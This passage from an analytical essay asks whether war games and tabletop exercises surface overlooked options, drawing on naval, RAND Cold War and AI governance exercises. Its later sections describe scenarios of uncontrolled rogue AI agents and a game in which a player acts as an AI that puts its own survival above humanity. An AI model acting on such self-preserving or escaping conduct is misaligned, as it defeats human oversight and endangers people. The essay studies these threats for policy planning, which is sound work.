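These results are encouraging for war games, but they provide little direct evidence about whether games reveal missing options. Green scored the forecasts against a short list of possible decisions for each conflict, so the experimenter had already listed the options. A role-play could predict perfectly without producing any option that was not on the list, or predict badly and still be very useful because the players tried something feasible that the real parties had overlooked. At most, Green's results make it more plausible that players under pressure will do things that people who only think about a conflict do not expect.

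### Groups, dissenters and imagined failures

Groups do less well in experiments that count ideas. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) compared groups who talked together with the pooled lists of the same number of people working alone. In 18 of the 22 earlier comparisons it reviewed, the people working alone did better. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

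Their own four experiments pointed to a simple cause, that only one person in a group can talk at a time. In one of them, participants sat in separate rooms and could speak only when nobody else in their group of four was speaking. This rule alone cut their output to roughly half that of people who could speak freely. While waiting, they may have forgotten their ideas or been unable to develop new ones.

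The Berlin format avoids part of this problem because Red and Blue work at the same time in different rooms. But the four members of each team still have to take turns speaking. An organiser could get more options from them by having each member write some down privately before the team discusses its strategy, which would add only a few minutes to each session.

The brainstorming groups had no opponents. Disagreement might make up for some of the loss, but it seems to matter whether the disagreement is sincere. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which someone sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone was assigned to argue against the majority as a devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of three versions of the devil's advocate.

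A Red team is like a devil's advocate in that the organisers assign its role and everyone knows that its members do not really want what they are fighting for. But Red players do want to win, and Blue cannot dismiss a blocked road as easily as a speech. The experiment does not show whether the similarities or the differences matter more, but it suggests recruiting Red players who already doubt the plan, when such people are available.

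Planners can also look for problems without an opponent by running a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) varied whether people were explaining a past or future event and whether its outcome was certain. People gave more reasons when the outcome was certain, while placing the event in the past made little difference by itself. So planners should give more reasons when told that the plan has failed than when asked why it might fail, even if the imagined failure is set next year.

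Experiments on imagining that an event has already happened examined how many reasons people gave for it and of what kind, not whether the reasons were correct. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the pre-mortem, therefore overstated the finding when he wrote in 2007 that this kind of thinking makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Having more reasons is still useful to someone checking a list, since each one may point to an adversary's move that the list lacks, and analysts can discard the bad ones later.

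### The comparison that a fair test needs

None of these experiments compared an opposed game with asking people to list options alone. A fair test would randomly assign people to one or the other, with the same number of people, briefing and amount of time in each condition. The researchers would pool the options from each condition, including those that teams wrote down and rejected, and merge duplicates by the same rule, preferably without knowing which condition an option came from. Experts would judge which options were feasible and good.

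RAND researchers Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, compared the quantity and quality of decisions in three games with those in real crises. Their comparison helps to show whether games are realistic, but not whether the players would have found as many options by listing them on paper instead of playing.

Equal time is a demanding standard because games are slow. The Berlin plan involved about 12 principal participants and two full days of strategy sessions, which is 192 person-hours at eight hours a day. The graduate students who listed 180 actions between them spent about 18 person-hours. If the same 12 officials listed options alone for two days, they would probably run out of ideas long before the end. Someone with a fixed budget might therefore prefer a second control group that spreads the same total hours over more people, such as 128 people who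 each write lists for an hour and a half.

The lists would probably produce more options in total in either version. But the total doesn't measure what Schelling thought games were for, so the researchers should also count how many options in each pool are absent from the other. In the earlier example, a game produced 60 options and separate lists produced 180. If 15 of the 60 appear on nobody's list, the game was still worth playing if one of those 15 would change the decision.

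## How scenarios, players and umpires shut options out

An option from an exercise reaches a strategy list only if the scenario leaves room for it, a player proposes it, the umpire allows it, and someone writes it down. A count of the options a game produced therefore leaves out any that failed at one of these stages.

### What Nimitz remembered

Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American Pacific fleet in the Second World War, made the best-known claim that games can anticipate almost everything. Between the world wars, officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, had repeatedly played out a war with Japan. Nimitz (1960), in *An Address to Naval War College*, spoke there and then took questions, some of them on the usefulness of war gaming.

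According to the lecture as quoted in Hanley's *Planning for the Kamikazes* (2017), so many people had played the war in so many ways that nothing in it came as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics towards the end of the war". (Kamikaze pilots deliberately crashed their aircraft into ships.) A Hoover Institution essay, which cites the college's recording, ends the quotation at "surprise" and so leaves out the exception. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame history* (2019), a blog review, repeats a third version from a book by the naval historian Norman Friedman, in which "someone or other at the college" had at some time experienced everything that happened in the Pacific except the kamikazes.

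The first two versions are about what commanders expected, while the third is about the pooled list of moves from everyone who ever played. The third could be true and the others false, because a move that came up once, in a 1935 game, would be on the pooled list but could still surprise an officer who had left the college long before. Nimitz was a student there in 1922–23, according to Sea History (2020), which adds that he was playing to his audience in 1960. Hanley, who wants the navy to play many more games, also calls the statement an exaggeration.

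The surviving records support part of this claim. Vlahos, in *The Blue Sword*, counts 318 games from 1919 to 1941. Of the 136 strategic games, 127 were against Japan. In 1929, players planned an October landing of several divisions south of Manila, 15 years before American troops returned to the Philippines in October 1944. By 1935, players were crossing the Pacific from island to island, much as the navy later did. Lillard (2013), in *Playing War*, also finds from the college's records that ideas the navy later used in combat developed steadily in the games.

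But the scenarios set limits that players could not change. Up to 1933, the big game against Japan always opened with a Japanese invasion of the Philippines, Friedman said in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), an online discussion of the games. The final American objective was to capture the Ryukyu Islands and impose a blockade. Vlahos found no game in which the idea of invading Japan itself came up, though American planners were preparing to do so by 1945. Because the games stopped short of the home islands, nobody playing Japan had to work out how to defend them.

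This may help to explain why nobody thought of kamikazes, which were the tactic of a navy that could no longer win by ordinary means. It can't be the whole explanation, because one game in 1939 began in the third year of the war, with the final assault on the Philippines about to start. The real kamikaze attacks began at much the same point, so this scenario allowed for the option, but apparently no player proposed it.

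Kamikazes weren't the only surprise. HotAir's *The games the Marine Corps plays* (2023) points out that American torpedoes did not work properly and that Japanese pilots and aircraft were better than American ones. These were mistakes about what a move would achieve, not missing moves, but such mistakes can change a decision just as easily. The atomic bomb is an even more obvious example of a surprise, since it is very unlikely that any game before 1941 included one.

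Even where Nimitz's memory is accurate, it is weak evidence that the games' list was complete. Nobody wrote down before the war which moves the games had covered, so the comparison was made afterwards, when people already knew what to look for. Among hundreds of games, some move will resemble almost any event if it is described loosely enough. The games match the real campaign very well if the move is described as "advance from island to island", but less well if the description includes which islands, in what order and with what forces.

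Researchers could still run a fairer test, because the Hoover Institution has digitised much of the college's gaming material from about 1885 to 1945. One group could list the moves in the games, and a second group, who had not seen that list, could list the moves in the war at the same level of detail. If the second list had 100 moves and 90 of them were also in the games, the games would have covered 90 per cent of the moves made in the war. This would not show what share of the available moves the games covered, because the second list would leave out options that neither side used.

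### Two Cold War games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists, working in separate divisions, each built a game about international politics called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history that draws on RAND's archives, compares the two. Players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' game. In one run, the United States and the Soviet Union attacked each other with hydrogen bombs in their early moves, and a third player, running an invented Middle East, then occupied them both. The social scientists played their game four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon.

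The mathematicians and the social scientists played different games, so their results don't show that mathematicians are readier to drop bombs. The mathematicians' players managed 19 countries between them by adjusting quantities such as crop yields and military forces. A hydrogen bomb attack was an entry in a table, and in the basic case the target lost 50 per cent of its capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its military strength. The social scientists had experts on each region play its governments, with few fixed rules. Referees ruled on the moves, and a "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. The third and fourth runs of this game each lasted about a month.

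The two games differed in their players, rules and realism, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that realism made the social scientists' players feel the weight of their decisions. It also concedes that the mathematicians' players may simply have been testing the limits of the game, or not taking it very seriously. RAND would have had to give each group the other's game to separate these explanations.

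Some better evidence suggests that playing a role changes what people are willing to do. W. P. Davison, who worked with the social scientists, recalled that players who had called for bold policies in lectures and publications became as cautious in the game as the governments they had criticised. Their profession can't explain the change, because they were the same people in both settings. Reid Pauly studied 26 games from 1958 to 1972 that followed the social scientists' model, and players used nuclear weapons in only two. Senior officials and strategists were more reluctant to use them than other players were, so who the players are probably matters too.

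All the players in both games knew that nuclear weapons existed. Yet a list compiled from the social scientists' moves would have left out the use of those weapons, the most important military option of the Cold War. A list from the mathematicians' game would have included it but missed other options. The game's designers never considered an accidental or unauthorised launch, and its one political scientist complained that it allowed no real political action. In the social scientists' game, by contrast, the Soviet team pursued a conspicuously peaceful foreign policy while it kept modernising its forces, which made the NATO players doubt their whole plan for a war in Europe.

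The instructions to players in the social scientists' game also shut options out. The American team could follow any strategy it thought best, but the other teams had to act as they believed their governments would, a distinction Schelling also drew in 1961. RAND therefore searched for options most freely on the American side, which its experts presumably knew best, and restricted the search on the Soviet side, where a missing option does more damage to the analysis.

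### Rulings before Midway

From 1 to 4 May 1942, Japanese commanders rehearsed their plan to capture Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, in a game aboard the battleship *Yamato*. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome ran the game and was its chief umpire. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* describes the episode that made the game notorious. The player in charge of the American forces sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese aircraft carriers. An umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink two carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. *Kaga* was still sunk, but it returned in a later game about the next operation. American aircraft destroyed both ships in the real battle a month after the rehearsal.

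The ruling is easier to defend than it looks, though people often tell this as a story about a commander who ignored a warning. The bombers in the game flew from the island. In the battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers without hitting a ship. Dive bombers, which were much more accurate than bombers flying level at high altitude, destroyed the carriers. So even three hits was too many for the attack that the American player had proposed.

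Ugaki could therefore have been right to reject the attack on the carriers by high-level bombers from Midway, a poor option, and still have been wrong about surprise attacks by American aircraft in general, which included a very good one. An umpire who rejects a specific attack should ask whether a close variant would work. If Ugaki had asked the American player to try again with dive bombers, the ruling might have improved the plan.

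The story may also be untrue, at least in part. No records of the game survive, and the only account comes from Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded *Akagi*'s air group and wrote it in 1951. He recalled that Ugaki often set aside the umpires' rulings and that every operation in the plan went off without difficulty in the game. But historians have found serious errors elsewhere in his writing. For example, he claimed that the Japanese carriers were minutes from launching their own strike when the dive bombers arrived, but official records show the aircraft were still in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender. The museum's curator, Rob Doane, warns against taking the story at face value.

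Fuchida's general picture is more plausible than its details, given what historians know about Japanese methods. Friedman said that in Newport's games, each side could make things go very wrong for the other. He suspected that the Japanese used a game more as a rehearsal, carrying out their operation and then asking whether anything could go wrong. But they had not always treated games as a formality. According to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, Japanese naval leaders credited games with insights that helped them win their war against Russia in 1904–05.

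### Millennium Challenge 2002

Umpires reversed a much larger loss 60 years later, in front of many witnesses, during Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise that combined computer simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, led the opposing side, a fictional country that closely resembled Iraq. He struck first with missiles and small boats and sank much of the American fleet. The organisers refloated the ships, continued the exercise, and later restricted what the opposing force could do. Van Riper gave up the command and complained publicly that the exercise had become scripted.

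The organisers argued in their defence that they had assembled thousands of people to try out new ways of operating, and that a fleet sunk in the Gulf would have had nothing to do for the rest of the exercise. *Faking wargames*, a USS Clueless blog post from August 2002, took a similar view, arguing that nobody can predict the course of a war and that the exercise was valuable because it let commanders practise skills they would need in a real one.

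This is a good reason for refloating the ships, and doing so didn't harm the search for options. The surprise attack had already happened, so anyone checking the American plan could add it to the list and find out whether real boats and missiles could do as much damage as the simulated ones. Starting again may also have helped the search, because it gave Van Riper a chance to find a second way to win.

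The later restrictions are much harder to defend if the exercise is used as a test. Nobody knows what Van Riper would have tried without them, and an American success against a restricted opponent is weak evidence of how the plan would do against a free one. The organisers could have avoided much of the dispute by dividing the exercise into a free phase to test the plan and a scripted phase presented only as training for the troops.

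### What reaches the report

A move that players made but nobody reported is hard to document, because the report is often the only record. One result of the Newport games was reported but took years to have an effect. Vlahos describes a 1923 game in which the American fleet reached the southern Philippines with 15 of its largest ships still in action. In a 1928 game it had 10 battleships still afloat there at the end, and in 1933 only 7 came through the crossing undamaged. The players had evidence for a decade that a direct crossing would bring heavy losses.

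In a 1933 assessment of the losses, the college's evaluator, a navy captain, wrote that most of the surviving battleships had underwater damage and that the southern Philippines had no floating dry docks to repair them, while Japanese ships could go home to their dockyards. His account went to the Chief of Naval Operations, the head of the navy. Friedman, writing for the Hoover Institution, thinks this had never happened before, and says the account led the navy to replace its plan with the one it carried out in 1943–45. An army officer later commented that the army had known all along that the fleet could not arrive in time.

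This is probably the best evidence in favour of the Newport games, and Friedman (2018) argues in *Winning a Future War* that gaming contributed enormously to victory in the Pacific. But the same evidence also shows how much can depend on a single report. The Americans won, and if the evaluator had recorded only that, the slower advance might have stayed off the list of serious plans for longer.

Authors can also use a report to argue for a position. William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, used game results to attack a treaty that limited the size of navies. According to Friedman, Sims had overstated the power of British guns, and the American fleet did rather better with the right figures. In an editors' note, the *Naval War College Review* (2014) warns that it is easy to underestimate how much the interests of sponsors, superiors and even players can corrode a game.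 A sponsor who has already chosen a plan has a reason to prefer a report that leaves out the move that defeated that plan.

Some records become unusable by accident. RAND recorded the mathematicians' entire two-week game in 1954, but when a researcher came to consult the recordings, it no longer had a machine that could play them. Secrecy can also make records unavailable. Hanley complains that American defence and intelligence organisations often study the same conflict but rarely share the details of their games, so an option one discovers may never reach the others' lists.

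### Menus and free play

Designers can reduce the umpire's influence by giving players a fixed menu of moves with known consequences. The mathematicians at RAND wanted this because they hoped to test strategies scientifically, which requires games that other people can repeat. If 20 groups choose from the same six moves, an analyst can count how often each group chose each move and what followed. The RAND mathematician Robert Specht saw at the time that simple, repeatable games are unrealistic, and that making them realistic soon makes them too complicated to repeat.

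A more basic fault is that a menu cannot test whether the list is complete. Players limited to six moves cannot make a seventh, however many times the game is run. If all 20 groups stay within the six, they do so because the rules require it, and the result is no evidence that six is enough.

Detailed rules can also shut options out, even where players may propose what they like. Newport's umpires worked out the effects of gunfire between battleships with 45 calculations for every three minutes of battle, using about 200 pages of tables. This made their rulings consistent for the kind of fighting the tables covered, but a player who proposed something quite different would have needed an umpire willing to improvise.

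Free play allows new moves but gives the umpire more power. The social scientists' referees at RAND could reject a move as unreasonable given a country's history, and that judgment is a matter of opinion. Two umpires may rule differently on the same proposal, so a difference between two runs may come from the umpires instead of the players. The same is true when the umpire is a language model.

The umpire also controls what players know, which affects how many strategies they have. Hanley gives an example in which Red has three moves and Blue has two. If Blue must choose without knowing Red's move, it has two strategies. If Blue sees Red's move first, a strategy has to specify a reply to each of Red's three moves, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Six of the eight make Blue's reply depend on Red's move, and an umpire who withholds that information rules them out.

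The two formats work best in sequence. Organisers can use free play to collect moves, add the feasible ones to a menu, and then use the menu to compare them over many runs. The menu should still have a blank line where players can write in other moves. Someone should record each of these, but the umpire doesn't have to work out what every one would cause.

### The records that a test needs

The college's more recent Halsey games, in which students and faculty study possible future wars, show the value of recording moves that nobody played. In game 15 the Red team considered three opening moves and chose one. The record included the other two, and one of them became Red's opening in game 16. In a diagram of the whole series, the analysts also gave each side an "other" branch to represent plans not yet examined.

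Hanley recommends that every game keep a record of the moves, the umpires' rulings, what each side knew, any part the players replayed, and the options they considered but did not play. To test completeness, the organisers must also fix the strategy list at a stated level of detail before the game starts, and give a copy to someone who can't alter it. Otherwise whoever wrote the list may decide afterwards that an existing entry covered a surprising move. The umpire must also give a reason for every rejection, because only some reasons justify leaving an option off the list.

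| Why the umpire rejected the move | Example | What to do with the option |
|---|---|---|
| The side lacks the means | A country uses a weapon it does not have | Leave it off, unless the side could get the means in time |
| It would achieve little | Level bombers attack moving ships | Keep it with a low value, and try close variants |
| The real government would not do it | A cautious leadership takes a reckless risk | Keep it with a low probability |
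| It would disrupt the exercise | A surprise attack sinks the fleet on the first day | Keep it, and play it in a separate run |

Players also reject moves, usually before the umpire hears of them, so each team needs someone to record the ideas it discusses and drops, and why. In a game about AI governance, for example, a team may drop a response only because nobody present has the authority to order it.

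Recording which moves the umpire rejects, and why, can change the result a good deal. Suppose the players propose 20 distinct moves, and 12 are already on the list the organisers fixed beforehand. The umpire rejects five of the other eight, one because it is impossible and four because there is no time to play them. A report that covers only the moves played would show three new options. The full record would show seven feasible ones, four of which still need to be played.

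## What AI governance exercises have added to the list of responses

Researchers have run hundreds of exercises on how governments and companies might handle advanced AI. Most organisers wanted to teach the players or learn what governments should prepare, and few set out to test a strategy list. Their reports describe many responses, but identifying the new ones takes some care.

These exercises produce three kinds of finding, and each affects a decision differently. One is a new option, a response that was available but missing from the list, which adds a row or a column to the table. For example, analysts who had thought only of halting or monitoring a suspect AI system might learn that they could also restrict it.

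An unavailable option is one that people knew about but could not carry out because they lacked the authority, the time or a plan. Being unavailable lowers the value of an existing row. When compliance and resistance were equally likely, restriction was worth 50 and monitoring 45. If an attempt at restriction can fail, and failure leaves the government with an outcome worth 20, restriction is the better choice only if its chance of success is greater than five in six.

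A pattern of behaviour is something players do in run after run, such as breaking agreements in secret. It adds nothing to the list, though it may be a reason to change the probabilities.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build advanced AI. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge started it as an unstructured role-play and gave it rules in 2019. Usually two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

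Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses two "policy actions", which can be anything its players think of, and decides where to direct its research effort on a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which others. At the top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen, and they can keep some of their choices secret.

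The facilitator resolves all the teams' moves at once, using judgement, dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and "soft" power. Suppose Microsoft signs a treaty to stop advancing AI but continues in secret, while China tries to hack into Microsoft's research. The facilitator decides whether the hack succeeds and tells China privately, and the other teams still know only about the treaty. When a team is ready to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator usually offers it the option to wait. If the team goes ahead, dice help to decide whether the system is safe.

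The main evidence on what players do comes from *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI or AI governance or were training to. The study draws on the experience of three facilitators, who relied heavily on memory because they had filled in a record form for only 17 games and written client reports on about a quarter of them all. Each facilitator answered the same questions in writing, and together they sorted the recurring strategies into 12 clusters.

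Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events. Companies lectured governments about safety but often neglected it themselves. The American and Chinese teams tended to form rival blocs, and in quite a few games the trailing bloc attacked to stop the other from deploying first. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team cheated.

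All of these are patterns of behaviour, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues think experts on international relations would have expected many of them. But the facilitators were surprised by how often, late in a game, one bloc led in cyber power while the other led in AI research, which made theft both tempting and feasible.

Some of the patterns come partly from the game's rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and the facilitators then observed that governments were slow and reactive. The designers also made the American team pass extra checks before it could nationalise a company, and the facilitators observed that nationalisation was easier in China. These results mainly reflect the designers' assumptions about the world.

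Other patterns depended less on the rules. Players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players knew about the risks and the facilitator offered that option in almost every game.

Delay was on the list, but no deploying team chose it. Players sometimes agreed to pause before anyone had reached that level, and the facilitators thought this often prevented a catastrophe. A list compiled only from the final turns would have left out delay, just as a list from the RAND social scientists' Cold War game would have left out nuclear weapons. The teams' refusal to delay is weaker evidence about what real companies would do, because players who have raced for four hours probably want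 to see how the game ends, and a bad dice roll hurts nobody.

New options are harder to find in the study, although players must have invented many. In a four-turn game, four teams taking two policy actions each per turn make 32 actions, so 43 such games would contain 1,376. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not pool these actions, but they give a few as examples, including one in which Tencent recruits AI researchers through its popular video games.

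The most promising candidate for addition to the list is an agreement that whichever side builds radically transformative AI first will leave the other side's government independent. This would remove much of the losing side's reason to attack. The facilitators came to see such a guarantee as critical, though they point out that the winner might break it. They do not report whether a player proposed it or they thought of it themselves after watching games go badly.

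They also complain of a "lack of innovation in policy responses", because players on government teams often struggled to think of inventive or effective regulation. The game's format is a simpler explanation than a shortage of good responses, though that is possible too. A team of two or three people that needs only two actions, and also has to plan research and negotiate, has little reason to look for a third. By contrast, the graduate students in Oklahoma who listed 26 actions each had about 90 minutes and no other task.

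The choice of teams excludes some options. In early games, the designers tried adding teams that neither did advanced AI research nor had the power to regulate it, and found that they had few moves and little effect. Leaving them out is reasonable for a game about a race, but it means that nobody explored what a small state, a court or a start-up might do. Players also narrowed the range of futures considered, often objecting to those in which one company became rich enough to dominate everyone else.

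Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They also compared notes over the years, so their recollections are not independent. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. One of the more striking patterns was that teams playing the Chinese government took AI safety at least as seriously as those playing the American one, but this may show only how Western players imagine China.

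The study mentions no list of expected responses fixed before the games, and it does not report whether the last games were still producing new responses. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that draws on research into governing advanced AI, and the study excludes games that used it. If the tree works as a menu, comparing those games with the ones in the study could show whether players invent fewer responses when they have one. Peter deLeon of RAND warned in 1973 that they might, according to *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009).

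### RAND's Day After games

RAND has run most of the other AI governance exercises, using a method it first applied to nuclear proliferation. *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* describes the original version, in which a group responds to a crisis and then examines what happened the day after, including how its first measures failed. The group then returns to the time before the crisis and considers what people could have done to prepare. RAND developed the method to survey opinion in Washington, repeating a game many times to identify the main schools of thought about a policy. This is closer to collecting options people already have in mind than to finding new ones.

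The AI version, which RAND calls Infinite Potential, includes Robot Insurgency, the exercise in which players advise the president about uncontrolled AI agents. Infinite Potential keeps the crisis and its sequel, and some groups also do the step back. The designers write both turns in advance and there is no opposing team, so an umpire would have little to decide, and the facilitator mostly leads the discussion.

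Smith and colleagues give the most detailed account of what such players wanted to do. Fifty people took part across the four runs, 17 of them current or former officials and 33 of them analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

| What participants wanted to do | Runs in which it came up | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down infected machines and vulnerable infrastructure | All four | A list of the systems at risk, and a way to switch them off with the companies' help |
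| Attack the rogue AI | All four | An effective weapon |
| Work with China against it | All four | A channel opened before the crisis |
| Tell the public what to do | Two | A plan, and agreement on what civilians should do |
| Communicate over networks the AI had not compromised | One | A secure system |

Almost everything in the table is an unavailable option. Participants readily thought of a shutdown, but the scenario already included one as an option the government was considering. Smith and colleagues do not print the courses of action that the players' fictional staffs supplied, so readers cannot tell which of the other responses came from players. The more unusual responses are the most likely to have come from them. Participants brainstormed ways to attack the AI, including electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, and some suggested that civilians might destroy dangerous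 machines themselves.

The last row is probably the most informative about completeness. All four groups recommended responses that needed large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the networks they would use to coordinate. Without that run, RAND's results would have omitted the need for secure communications. Since such a basic point came up in only one of four runs, more runs would probably have added others, and there are formulas for estimating how many.

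Participants also found that some responses ruled each other out. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to mobilise against it in the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once. So they looked for measures that would be useful whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be infected. An analyst who lists only one response for each culprit could miss these measures, which are especially valuable when nobody knows who the culprit is.

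Smith and colleagues say their list of desired capabilities and plans is not exhaustive. They do not report the run in which each response first appeared. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, so a response that first appeared in the fourth run might have come from those changes rather than from the players.

RAND's other scenarios produced similar results. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. An American company then claims to have already built AGI and asks the government for support. Participants suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. This is one of the few specific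 responses in the series that RAND credits to participants, though it may not have been new to the designers.

In the seven games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players, who included former officials, academics and law students, struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. The usual diplomatic, economic and cyber measures also seemed inadequate. RAND recommends investing in "asymmetric response options", but as its summary describes them, these could include almost any response.

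RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could destroy jobs faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could respond. RAND recommends trying out a universal basic income, shorter working weeks and national service before a crisis. It also proposes emergency spending that starts once job losses pass a set threshold. Most of these ideas are familiar. The emergency spending shows how to repair an unavailable option, because the government would settle the question of authority in advance. RAND's summary does not separate the players' ideas from those of its own researchers.

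Another synthesis from RAND also covers 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026. Its five scenarios, which range from a cyber surprise to energy politics on the Korean peninsula, concern a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". The economic report also uses one of these scenarios, Business and Civil Society, and its dates overlap, so the same games probably appear in both counts. Adding the counts to get 52 would be a mistake.

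RAND's summaries do not break down either count by scenario, so the overlap can only be given as a range. If each scenario had at least one game, and the economic report includes every Business and Civil Society game in the other report, the two reports share 1 to 22 games and cover 30 to 51 different ones. The Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Societal Warfare games used other scenarios, so they add 17 more, for a total of 47 to 68. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, its researchers have run hundreds of these simulations, so the reports probably cover only a minority of them.

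RAND's method of combining notes is also likely to lose new options. Its researchers looked for recurring themes in the Societal Warfare games. For the economic games, they used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes and then reviewed the result. Looking for recurring themes is a sensible way to find out what worries most players, but a summary of those themes will probably drop ideas that came up only once, which are more likely to be missing from an existing list.

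Exercises with more senior players had broadly similar results. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes Day After exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to evaluate the model and had to rely on what its developer told them.

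In the second turn, an equally capable model appeared with few safeguards and with its weights (the numbers that make it work) available to anyone. This removed the government's influence over the first developer. The finding that pressure on a developer can stop working therefore came from the designers, who wrote it into the scenario, while the officials contributed their reaction to it.

### Someone to play the AI

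In a Day After game, the adversary can make only the moves that the designers gave it. This seriously limits the game as a way to find missing options, because overlooking a single move by the AI was enough to reverse the choice between halting and monitoring.

The AI Futures Project fills this gap by having someone play the AI. Its exercise follows AI 2027, a forecast in which AI that can improve itself becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people, including a US president, a chief of staff and one person who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable. A facilitator guided the game, and dice determined the AI's values, producing an AI that would put its own survival ahead of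 what was right for humanity, though it was not evil.

Adler concedes that a real superintelligence would probably have better plans than any a human player could devise. Schelling's point about the things that would never occur to an analyst applies to everyone at the table. A human player can show that some moves are available to such an AI, and each one belongs on the list. But a plan that defeats the human player might fail against a real superintelligence. To the extent that the AI's interests oppose those of the other players, those players probably do better in the game than they would in reality.

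The *AI 2027* forecast has two endings, one disastrous for humanity and one not, and the exercise lets players look for others. Apart from the courses of action RAND supplies, these endings are the closest any of these exercises comes to a list fixed beforehand, although they are outcomes rather than responses. According to a teaching guide, *AI 2027* drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises. The guide does not record which responses came from those games or whether the last few added any. Adler's account covers a single run, so it can't show whether later games added responses either.

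RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about relations between states, which explores how national leaders might handle the development and spread of AGI amid economic, military and cultural problems. RAND presents its lessons as being about how nations might behave and how to design such games, which suggests the game produced patterns of behaviour more than new options. RAND's summary does not state how many times the game was run, whether there was a fixed list of responses or which responses players proposed.

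AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI also rehearse the aftermath of an AI disaster, according to the October 2026 Tom's Hardware report *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*.

### Mostly options that nobody could use

The published results are mainly unavailable options, mostly from RAND's games, and patterns of behaviour, mostly from Intelligence Rising. They include very few responses that a reader could confidently call new and credit to a player.

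Reports of these exercises contain few new options partly because of what the organisers asked for. RAND's notetakers recorded the issues that players had to judge, the capabilities they wished for and the "playbooks", or prepared plans, they wanted. If a player invents a response that nobody can yet carry out, it will therefore appear in the report as a capability the player wanted. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents its results as capabilities and playbooks, including better biological surveillance and early warning. The scarcity of new options in such reports is therefore weak evidence that players found none.

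Finding out that an option is unavailable still helps anyone checking a strategy list. Schwarz's second condition was that every option on the list should be within the agent's power, and these games have tested this much better than they have tested whether anything is missing. For example, an analyst who lists "shut down the infected systems" at full value now has good reason to lower that value. The players lacked a real government's full staff and secret plans, but many had worked in government, and the European exercises used senior officials.

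Finding that an option is unavailable in a crisis can also suggest a preparation to add to the list. Once the AI agents have spread, it is too late to open a channel to Beijing, but a government could open one today. A list that already includes "work with China" as a crisis response may therefore still lack "set up a channel with China about rogue AI" as a preparation. The Day After method's step back is designed to find such options, but unfortunately only some groups take it.

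RAND could learn more about new options from its existing notes. Its researchers could put all the runs of one scenario in date order, start with the courses of action that the staffs supplied, and count the responses in each run that had not appeared before. They would need to allow for changes to the scenario and include ideas that only one player mentioned. RAND also plans to repeat scenarios with some of the missing capabilities and plans in place. If players in those games can shut down the infected machines and the AI still escapes, they will have to think of another response.

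## Language models as players and umpires

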